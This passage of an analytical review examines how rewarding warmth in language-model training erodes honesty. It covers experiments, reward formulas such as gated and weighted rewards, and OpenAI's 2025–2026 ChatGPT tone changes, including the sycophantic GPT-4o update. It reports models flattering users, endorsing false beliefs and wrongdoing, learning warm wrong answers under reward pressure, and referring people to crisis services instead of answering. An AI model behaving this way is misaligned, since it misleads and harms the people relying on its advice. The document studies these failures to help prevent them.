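Adaptive training preserved honesty better than warm training in all three models, although it was slightly worse on the factual tests. It also reduced sycophancy, which was very high before training. In the sycophancy test, a user states an opinion on philosophy, politics or language research, and the model chooses an answer to a related question. Llama chose the answer that matched the user's view 96% of the time before training and 90% after. Many of these questions have no right answer, so some of the agreement may be harmless.

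Adaptive training also did not make the models reliably more supportive. On CounselBench, which scores replies to mental-health questions on a scale of 1 to 5, Llama rose from 3.47 to 3.57 but Qwen3 fell from 3.95 to 3.69. Llama also got worse at writing code, falling from 43% to 32%. The abstract's claim that adaptive tone improves both empathy and reliability holds only for some models and tests.

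Instructions alone gave even less predictable results. A prompt to be warm in every reply lowered GPT-4o-mini's TriviaQA score from 73% to 62%, though the marking required an exact match and may have penalised harmless rewording. With a prompt to be warm only on emotional topics, the model scored 75%, but its counselling replies became too cold. They scored 3.35 for empathy, compared with 3.67 under a prompt forbidding emotional language. In Llama, the prompt to be warm in every reply raised the mathematics score from 39% to 65% but halved the medical reasoning score.

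Shi and colleagues also ran one experiment with reinforcement learning, using the PERM reward, which scores how well a reply fits the user's situation. Qwen2.5 7B's CounselBench score rose from 3.59 to 3.92, while its TriviaQA score fell from 35% to 29% and its MASK score from 0.26 to 0.20. This was a single run without a neutral comparison, and the fall on MASK could be chance. The reward included a judge's rating of accuracy, but the judge had no reference answer to check against, so on questions it couldn't answer itself, it could easily rate a confident but wrong reply as accurate.

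### When the question comes with an emotion

Users often express distress while asking a factual question. For a test called EmoFact, Shi and colleagues added a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after each of 1,664 questions. They tested Llama and DeepSeek, with and without the task-matched training.

On the factual tests, emotional wording changed average accuracy by about 2 points at most, and the warm models weren't clearly more affected than the originals. This conflicts with the larger gap that Ibrahim and colleagues found for sadness. Different models, different training or the small number of questions could explain this. EmoFact also doesn't systematically combine an emotion with a false belief, which was the worst case in the earlier experiment.

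Medical reasoning suffered more. The original Llama's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred people to crisis services instead of answering. The accuracy score should therefore count an unnecessary referral as a failure to answer. Accuracy was 42% when the emotional sentence came before the question and 17% when it came after, so training prompts should include both orders. But honesty on MASK rose with emotional wording in all six versions tested, by 5 to 24 points.

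### Choosing a score for warmth

A reward that combines accuracy and warmth needs a measure of each, and warmth is harder to measure. Ibrahim and colleagues used SocioT Warmth, the GPT-2 warmth score from the HumT study. Shi and colleagues checked this score and several others against people's ratings of empathy, using pairs of replies. Each pair included an empathetic reply. In half of the pairs, the other reply was unempathetic but similar in length and content, and in the rest it was a short neutral answer.

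| Scorer | Agreement with people, similar length | Agreement with people, short neutral rival | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocioT Warmth | 51% | 12% | 31% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 57% | 99% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Small classifier trained on empathy ratings | 61% | 91% | 76% |

SocioT Warmth did worse than chance overall because it usually preferred the short neutral answer. The warm models in the Nature study wrote shorter replies, so part of the rise in their warmth scores could come from length. But people also rated those replies as warmer, so the models probably did become warmer.

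The best averages, 78% to 80%, overstate how well the scorers work because they come mostly from the easy pairs. When the two replies were of similar length, no scorer got above 61%, though true performance is somewhat better because near-ties counted as disagreements. Policy training often compares several similar drafts from one model, which is closer to this harder case. A designer should therefore choose a scorer by its results on replies of similar length and give it only a modest influence on the reward.

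### Why a weighted sum can favour the false answer

The obvious way to combine the two scores is to add them:

reward = accuracy + w × warmth

Suppose the policy writes two replies to the person who plans to cough through a heart attack. One corrects the belief and tells them to call an ambulance, scoring 1 for accuracy and 0.4 for warmth. The other agrees and praises their quick thinking, scoring 0 for accuracy and 0.9 for warmth. If the reward is accuracy plus w times warmth, the agreeing reply gets the higher reward when 0.9w > 1 + 0.4w, or w > 2.

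The safe limit on the warmth weight w depends on how clearly the accuracy score separates the replies. The agreeing reply wins once w exceeds the difference in accuracy divided by the difference in warmth. If an unsure judge gives the correcting reply 0.7 for accuracy and the agreeing one 0.3, the limit falls from 2 to 0.8. With ordinary votes, the voters' habits determine w, and it can be too high without anyone noticing.

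Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what training does next. Let p be the share of the starting model's replies that agree with the false belief. For the ideal policy, that share changes by:

change in agreement = p(1 − p) · (m_agree − m_correct) / Z

Here m_agree is the average of e^(r/β) among the agreeing replies, m_correct is the same average among the correcting ones, and Z is the average over all replies. Agreement rises whenever m_agree is larger. If the starting model agrees 20% of the time, all its replies score like the two above, and β is 0.1, the ideal policy agrees in these shares of its replies:

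| Weight on warmth | Correcting reply's reward | Agreeing reply's reward | Share of replies that agree after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.90 | 0.2% |
| 2.2 | 1.88 | 1.98 | 40% |
| 3 | 2.20 | 2.70 | 97% |

Comparing the average reward of each kind of reply is enough when training pressure is weak. When it is strong, the exponential gives the highest scores most of the influence, so a few agreeing replies with very high rewards can increase agreement even if agreeing replies score lower on average. A designer should therefore also read the top-scoring replies to messages with false beliefs.

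Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing it. In the example with w at 2.2, the penalty is 0.1, which equals the agreeing reply's lead. This brings agreement back to 20% but no lower, because the method is designed only to prevent an increase. Applying the penalty also requires someone to know that the user's belief is false.

Lowering w doesn't always weaken the incentive for warmth, because common training methods rescale rewards. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the policy writes several replies to each message. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a question is so hard that all four replies are wrong, with warmth scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With w at 1, the adjusted rewards are about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. With w at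 0.1, both the differences and the standard deviation are ten times smaller, so the adjusted rewards are the same. On these questions, the policy learns to give warmer wrong answers just as quickly at the lower weight.

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran into a similar problem with length. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems correctly and in no more than 4,000 tokens. Staying short was much easier than being right, so the model learned to do that first, and its accuracy dropped early in training. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers were too long, and only 0.25 made a clear difference. Sounding warm is probably also easier to learn than being right, though they didn't test this.

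### Counting warmth only when the answer is correct

A gated reward removes the trade between the two scores:

reward = accuracy + w × warmth if the answer is correct, otherwise accuracy alone

The agreeing reply now gets 0 however warm it is, and the correcting reply gets 1 + 0.4w, so no value of w can reverse their order. When all four replies to a hard question are wrong, they all get 0, and the policy learns nothing from their warmth. Among correct replies, the warmer one still gets a higher reward, so training encourages the policy to add a kind sentence to the correction.

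Liu and colleagues tested such a gate on length by rewarding short answers only if they were correct. On AIME, a set of difficult competition problems, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO. With their own method, GDPO, which adjusts each reward separately before adding them, it rose from 53.1% to 57.7%. However, more answers exceeded the length limit; with GDPO, the share rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. On the easier MATH problems, the gate didn't improve accuracy. A gate on warmth might similarly make an assistant less warm on hard questions, where fewer of its replies would receive the bonus, but that seems an acceptable tradeoff for fewer false answers.

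Developers already use gates for other qualities. *Thyme* (2025), which trained a model to examine images by writing code, gave extra rewards for consistent reasoning and working code only when the final answer was correct.

A simple gate needs a verdict of right or wrong, but many answers are partly right. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) proposes multiplying the rewards so that the bonus grows with the score for the task. For warmth, this could be:

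reward = accuracy × (1 + w × warmth)

With multiplication, warmth adds nothing to the reward if accuracy is 0, but the protection is weaker when accuracy is partial. Suppose one reply scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.4 for warmth, and another scores 0.5 and 0.9. The less accurate reply gets the higher reward once w exceeds 0.6 with the sum, or about 2.3 with multiplication. Multiplication gives the designer more room for error in choosing w, but the designer still has to limit it.

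A gate also can't stop a correct reply from being too warm. "Coughing won't help, but what a brilliant question from such a thoughtful person" passes the accuracy check and gets the warmth bonus for its flattery. Scoring warmth by how closely it matches the level the user wants should prevent most of this.

### Questions with no checkable answer

The gate fails where warmth matters most. A user might write, "My manager took credit for my work again. She's trying to push me out, isn't she?" Nobody on the training team knows what the manager intends. If the accuracy check returns 0 for questions it can't settle, the policy gets no reward for warmth on such messages and may become cold with people who are upset. If it returns 1, the gate is always open for these messages, and the reply that confirms the user's suspicion will probably get the larger bonus. If an AI judge decides, its own bias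 toward agreement can open the gate.

Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, avoid the need for a correct answer by comparing a model with itself. They first collect the model's answer to a question and its supporting evidence without any pressure. Then they add pressure, such as a claim to be an expert, and reward the new reply for not contradicting the original:

pressure score = 1 − probability that the reply contradicts the pressure-free answer

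A separate language model estimates that probability. For the message about the manager, the team could remove "isn't she?" and any plea for support, keep the facts, and record what the assistant concludes. If the assistant says the evidence doesn't show a plan to push the user out, it should say the same when the user is desperate for agreement. Adding a sentence of sympathy doesn't contradict the original answer, so this score wouldn't penalise warmth.

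The full reward has other terms, because a model could do well on the pressure score by ignoring what users tell it. For each question, the team wrote two sets of evidence that support opposite conclusions, and rewarded the model for changing its answer when the evidence changed. They also penalised hedging and agreement with the opinion the user was pushing. Training on 800 groups of such examples reduced sycophancy in all five models tested. Sycophancy fell by up to 17 points on a separate test in which the prompt suggests a wrong answer, a kind of pressure that training hadn't included.

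The experiment didn't measure warmth, and the method has two drawbacks for personal advice. The pressure-free answer may be wrong or unkind, and the reward would then teach the policy to stick to it. The penalty on hedging is risky because "I can't tell from this what she intends" is the honest answer about the manager. A team using this reward for personal problems should drop that penalty or restrict it to questions where the evidence is clear.

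Another option is to use separate scales for how a reply treats the evidence and how it treats the person. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) does this for whole conversations in which a simulated user keeps pushing for agreement. Seven rules cover sycophancy, including whether the assistant changes its position without new evidence and whether its praise and blame are proportionate. Three others cover whether it acknowledges what the user shared, represents it accurately and leaves personal decisions to the user. None of these requires knowing what the manager intends.

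The eight models tested tended to give in under sustained pressure, but telling them to put accuracy first made most of them colder. The separate scales showed this loss of warmth, which a sycophancy score alone would have missed. A reward that only penalised agreement could also make a model colder. The rules were written for testing, and nobody appears to have trained a model on them. Training on them would require an AI judge whose scores agree with people's.

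The most sensible reward design for a general assistant combines two methods. When a message has a checkable answer, warmth counts only if the reply gets that answer right. When it doesn't, the reward compares the reply with the pressure-free answer and scores the acknowledgement separately. Many messages need both methods. In the coughing example, the claim about heart attacks has a reference answer, but the best way to respond to the fear doesn't.

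No published experiment appears to have trained an assistant with a gate on warmth, although Ibrahim and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both call for rewards that combine warmth with accuracy. A useful trial would train the same model with four different rewards: accuracy alone, a weighted sum, a gate, and a gate plus the pressure score. The training messages should include sad users with false beliefs, since those produced some of the largest losses in accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies. Such examples could help because a gate can reward a kind correction only if the model sometimes writes one.

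## Testing tone before and after release

A reward can do well in training trials and still produce an assistant that people find cold or ingratiating, because real users bring moods, histories and follow-up questions that the trials lacked. The best public record of this problem comes from ChatGPT. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's tone or formatting at least ten times between April 2025 and October 2026, sometimes in response to complaints about earlier changes.

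### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of what went wrong.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

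Suppose the reward scores an honest reply 0.3 above a flattering one, and three changes each shift the gap by 0.12 towards flattery. After any one change, the honest reply still leads by 0.18, but after all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.06. If β, the drift penalty, is 0.1 and the starting model is equally likely to write either reply, the ideal policy writes about six honest replies for every flattering one after a single change, but nearly two flattering replies for every honest one after all three. Testing each change separately can't reveal this reversal, so a developer has to test the combined model.

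OpenAI's automated tests of the combined model and the ratings and usage data from a small number of users who tried it in an A/B test generally looked good. Some of the specialists who chat with each model before release said that its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the release checks measured sycophancy, although people at the company had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI chose to go with the users' approval over the specialists' unease and released the update.

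By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the model's behavior. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A few days later it promised that problems with a model's personality could block a release, even when user tests look good.

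This is the only update described here for which OpenAI has publicly linked a change in tone to a particular reward. OpenAI didn't report the weight of the thumbs reward, the results of the A/B test, or a training run without that reward. The thumbs data therefore likely contributed to the change, but this hasn't been proven.

### From too cold to too soothing

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and users complained that it felt cold. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted mistakes in the launch and gave paying users access to GPT-4o again, according to Particle News. According to the same summary, researchers at Hugging Face, an AI company, found that GPT-5 set fewer boundaries on sensitive prompts and referred people to human help less often than an earlier OpenAI model. This suggests that a model with a colder tone isn't necessarily more cautious.

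OpenAI responded by making GPT-5 less formal and having it use phrases such as "good question" and "great start" more often. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that internal tests showed no increase in flattery. That could be true if the tests measured agreement with false claims, because saying "good question" doesn't endorse any claim. But if an assistant praises most questions, the praise is a stock phrase that a test for agreement won't detect.

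Later that year, OpenAI updated the default model with advice from more than 170 mental health clinicians. Digital Watch's *New ChatGPT model reduces unsafe replies by up to 80%* says the updated model offers grounding steps to people in distress and encourages contact with other people. OpenAI measured three problems, including unhealthy emotional reliance on AI. In November 2025 the company released GPT-5.1 Instant, which OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) presents as warmer than its predecessor. In one launch example, a stressed user asks for relaxation tips, and the older GPT-5 replies with a list under an emoji heading.

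In February 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 Instant a more measured tone and made it put the most important information first. Altman called this "Not a huge change" (The Decoder, *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality*, 2026). In the same week, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that GPT-4o still had the highest sycophancy score of any OpenAI model and was at the centre of several lawsuits over self-harm and delusions. Yet users petitioned to keep it, and some called it a best friend (Quartz, 2026).

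Three weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) acknowledged that GPT-5.2 Instant had the opposite fault to coldness. The older model could sound "cringe" because it was overbearing or made unwarranted assumptions about people's intentions and emotions. The new model used fewer phrases like "Stop. Take a breath."

Outsiders can only guess where that phrase came from. It resembles the grounding steps that ChatGPT had learned to offer people in distress, so the model may have started using them with people who were only asking a question. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. When it announced the later updates, it mostly described how the replies had changed and didn't say whether it had altered the reward, the example answers or the system prompt.

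OpenAI's own example suggests that the improvement in GPT-5.3 was partial. A user asks, "why can't i find love in san francisco". GPT-5.2 opens with "you're not broken, and it's not just you", and OpenAI praises GPT-5.3 for leaving this out. But GPT-5.3's reply also tells the user that they aren't at fault, in its first sentence, in a section headed "You might not be the problem", and again near the end. It also has nine numbered sections, up from six. One example can't show how often either model writes this way, but it does show that a team can remove a phrase and still leave the reassurance and the lists in place.

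### Where ChatGPT's tone stands in late 2026

OpenAI's next changes were mostly to formatting. On 5 May 2026 it made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model. In *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), OpenAI promised less excessive formatting, fewer emojis and fewer unnecessary follow-up questions, while keeping the model's warmth. An update on 28 May reduced "overly long or bullet-heavy responses", according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes the company's notes. Mirchandani's *OpenAI just made GPT-5.5 Instant more fun to talk to* (2026) reports that a third update, on 24 June, made the model more conversational and better at giving advice.

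The launch page for GPT-5.5 also contains an example of premature approval. A user uploads some algebra and asks, "look okay?" The replies from the old and new models both open with yes and then find that the answer is wrong, but only GPT-5.5's reply goes on to reach the right one. OpenAI reasonably counts this as progress in mathematics, but a student who reads only the first line would still hand in the wrong answer.

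On 6 August, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol would avoid unnecessary formatting and correct users when agreeing wouldn't help. *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the example of a user asking a yes-or-no question, whether they can cycle to the beach without getting soaked. GPT-5.5 responds with a correct but needlessly detailed bulleted list of rain, wind and temperature, followed by a paragraph of caveats, while GPT-5.6 answers in a few sentences.

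GPT-6 arrived in ChatGPT's ordinary chats on 7 October. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, it can reply with plain text, side-by-side comparisons, diagrams or interactive tools such as calculators. On 29 October, OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for users of the free version and the cheaper Go plan. The main model on the Plus and Pro plans didn't change. OpenAI gave no reason for the difference, but free and paying users get different versions of GPT-6, so the flattery may have been worse in the free one.

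Eighteen months after withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI was still reducing flattery. Outsiders can't easily judge how much remains. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* (to "glaze" is to flatter) reports that some users think the flattery is as bad as ever, although the reporter's five tests suggested otherwise. Five tests by one person are too few to settle the question, and users annoyed enough to post complaints may not be typical.

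### Why quick ratings mislead

People usually rate advice before they have acted on it. Someone who asks for advice about a quarrel with a friend can click thumbs-up within seconds but may not know for days whether the advice helped.

A 2026 study in *Science*, led by Myra Cheng of Stanford University, examined how flattering advice affects people's intentions. Cheng also led the HumT experiments on human-like wording. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the researchers first gave advice questions to 11 leading language models. Some were Reddit posts from people asking whether they were at fault in a dispute, and the researchers chose posts where most readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models still endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of these cases. They also endorsed 47% of a set of deceptive,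 immoral or illegal actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

The team then ran two experiments with more than 2,400 participants in total. In the first, people read about a dispute and a reply from either a sycophantic model or one told to be critical but polite, then imagined being the person in the story. In the second, people chatted with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model about their own interpersonal problems. Afterwards, everyone rated how right they felt they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship.

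In both experiments, people who got sycophantic advice were significantly less likely to say they should apologise or change their behaviour, and more convinced that they were right. Yet participants preferred the sycophantic models, even when the advice was bad, and were more likely to say they would use them again.

These results don't prove that flattery alone made people stubborn, because the other model in the first experiment was deliberately critical. Its criticism may have made readers more willing to apologise than they would have been with no advice. The study also measured what people said they would do after a short interaction, and the magazine gives no effect sizes. Still, the second experiment involved people's own problems, so it is more relevant to an assistant than ratings of a stranger's story.

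If people prefer flattering replies and intend to come back for more, the usual measures of success, such as thumbs ratings, side-by-side votes and return visits, will all mislead designers by favouring flattery. A larger A/B test wouldn't help, because it would only measure the same preference more precisely.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak general preference for agreement. A reward averaged over all requests could therefore look nearly neutral while favouring flattery in personal disputes, where flattery may do most harm.

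### A release test for tone

A release test should compare the new version with the current one on the same messages. The table lists five checks and the problems in ChatGPT's record that each would probably have caught. The list relies on hindsight, since someone designing a test in early 2025 wouldn't have known which problems to expect.

| Check | What the team compares | What it would probably have caught |
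|---|---|---|
| Paired prompts | The same question with and without an emotion or a strong opinion | GPT-4o's encouragement of anger, GPT-5's coldness and GPT-5.2's assumptions about feelings |
| Repeated conversations | Many replies to one message, and early and late replies in long chats | Flattery in GPT-4o that was rare or grew with use |
| Counts by type of request | Stock phrases, lists, headings and emojis in each row of the style table | "Good question", "Take a breath" and bullet-heavy replies |
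| Expert review | Specialists' objections and the results of user tests | The decision to release the GPT-4o update |
| Follow-up after weeks | What users of each version did with the advice | Approval in the A/B test that reflected only first impressions |

For the paired prompts, a team could start with "Should I quit my job on Friday? I have two months' rent saved and no other offer." A second version adds "I'm furious with my boss", a third adds "I'm certain it's the right thing to do", and a fourth adds both. The reply can acknowledge the anger in the second and fourth versions, but the advice about money should be the same in all four. If the reply to the plain question tells the user to take a breath, it is responding to an emotion the user didn't express.

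Some variation will be unrelated to emotion. Scientific American cites research in which changing the pronouns, tone or other cues in a dispute could reverse a model's moral advice, so the team should add a few neutral paraphrases of the plain question as a control, as in the message-swap test.

The team needs to sample many replies to each test message. If a model flatters the user in 5% of its replies to a message, a sample of ten has only a 40% chance of including a flattering one (1 − 0.95^10), while a sample of sixty has a 95% chance. The team also needs conversations of 20 turns or more in which a simulated user keeps asking for agreement, because Dana Calacci, a researcher at Pennsylvania State University, has found that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people interact with a model.

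OpenAI now does something similar in one area, mental health. Its safety report *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) includes tests with adversarial simulated users. A tone test could use the same approach for everyday disputes and decisions. It should run each conversation with memory on and off, because OpenAI found after the April withdrawal that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases. Later models draw on more personal data, such as past chats and email, so this comparison matters more now than in 2025.

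The team should count phrases and lists separately for each type of request, because an overall average can hide a problem in one type. Suppose 90% of messages are practical and 10% are emotional. If lists fall from 60% to 50% of replies to practical messages but rise from 20% to 40% of replies to emotional ones, the overall share still falls from 56% to 49%. The team might report this as progress even though replies to people in distress got worse.

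The counts should also cover the purpose of each phrase, since GPT-5.3 dropped "you're not broken" but kept reassuring the user in other words. Human readers can label each sentence as reassurance, praise, advice or information, as in an audit for templated empathy. Testers should also check each language separately, because OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-5.3 could sound stilted in Japanese and Korean, and a list of English phrases can't detect that.

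Expert review is hard to design. The April 2025 case doesn't show that specialists should have a veto, because OpenAI hasn't said how often they felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. If they object to every second release, a veto would stop many good ones. Their objections also weren't specific to sycophancy, since some specialists were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

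A better rule is to pause the release until someone has tested the objection. The specialist supplies the conversations that felt wrong, and the team writes 50 similar messages and runs them on both versions. If the new version does worse, the release waits, regardless of the A/B result. Reviewers should also record their judgement before they learn how users voted, because it's hard to insist that something feels off when you know people like it.

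### Following up after weeks

The last check has to happen during a limited release. The team gives the new version to one randomly chosen group of users, keeps another on the old version, and contacts both groups about four weeks later. With users' permission, the team asks those who sought advice about a dispute whether they spoke to the other person, whether things improved, and whether they would follow the same advice again. No AI company appears to have published results from such a follow-up.

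The team needs about 1,560 answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 45% in the share of people who tried to make peace. If 40% of the people it contacts don't reply, it has to contact 2,600 per group. That is feasible for a service with a billion weekly users but difficult for a small company, which may only be able to detect larger effects.

Follow-up questions after a month should cover events in the user's life as well as feelings about the assistant, because satisfaction alone isn't a sufficient measure. After the April withdrawal, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is better than relying only on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But the people who petitioned to save GPT-4o were presumably satisfied with it for a long time, and some of them valued it because it validated their choices. Questions about events have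 limits too, because people's accounts of their own quarrels are biased, and someone who has been flattered for a month may sincerely report that the other person was to blame.

OpenAI's frequent updates make such a study difficult. It updated GPT-5.5 Instant 23 days after the launch and again 27 days after that, so a four-week follow-up wouldn't have finished before the next version arrived. One solution is to keep a small group of volunteers on an older version for several months and compare everyone else with them. The team would then measure the combined effect of several updates, which would also guard against a repeat of April 2025, when changes that looked good separately may have done harm together.

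### Whether users should choose the tone themselves

ChatGPT users can avoid some of these problems by changing their settings. By November 2025 they could choose from eight styles, including Friendly, Efficient, Candid and Cynical, as SD Times reported. Since December 2025 they have also been able to adjust warmth, enthusiasm, and the use of emojis and lists.

The case for settings is that people want different things. Some users found GPT-5 cold and others found GPT-5.2 overbearing, and no default could have pleased both groups. OpenAI made this argument when it withdrew the GPT-4o update, saying that one default can't suit 500 million people across every culture. A setting also gives clearer information than a vote, because someone who turns lists down has stated a preference about lists.

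But the default matters most if few people change it. Komando (2026), in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader*, writes that most people have never opened the tone settings. She gives no usage figures, but the claim is plausible because people rarely explore the menus of an app that works well enough. If one in ten of ChatGPT's billion weekly users changed the tone, 900 million would still get the tone OpenAI chose. The people who most need a less flattering assistant may be the least likely to ask for one, because they enjoy the flattery.

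A fixed setting is also crude, since the right amount of warmth depends on the request. Someone who turns warmth up after a bereavement will presumably also get a warmer tone when they ask about train times. If they turn lists down because they dislike them in personal advice, they may also lose them in technical instructions. The assistant should therefore treat the setting as an adjustment to its usual style for each kind of request.

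A tone that users choose can also reduce accuracy. Shi and colleagues found that an instruction to be warm in every reply lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on factual questions. A warmth setting that adds such an instruction could do the same. Users who choose a friendlier assistant haven't agreed to more mistakes, and the friendlier wording wouldn't alert them to those mistakes.

The release test should therefore cover the settings, but it can't cover every combination, because eight styles and four controls with three positions each would make 648 (8 × 3^4). A practical test would run the paired prompts and a set of factual questions on the default, on each control at its highest and lowest position, and on a few likely combinations, such as a friendly style with extra warmth and enthusiasm. The wording should change between settings, while the facts and advice stay the same. If the warmest setting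 produces more factual errors than the default, the developer should fix it or limit its warmth rather than rely on a warning in a menu, which only people who open the menu would see.
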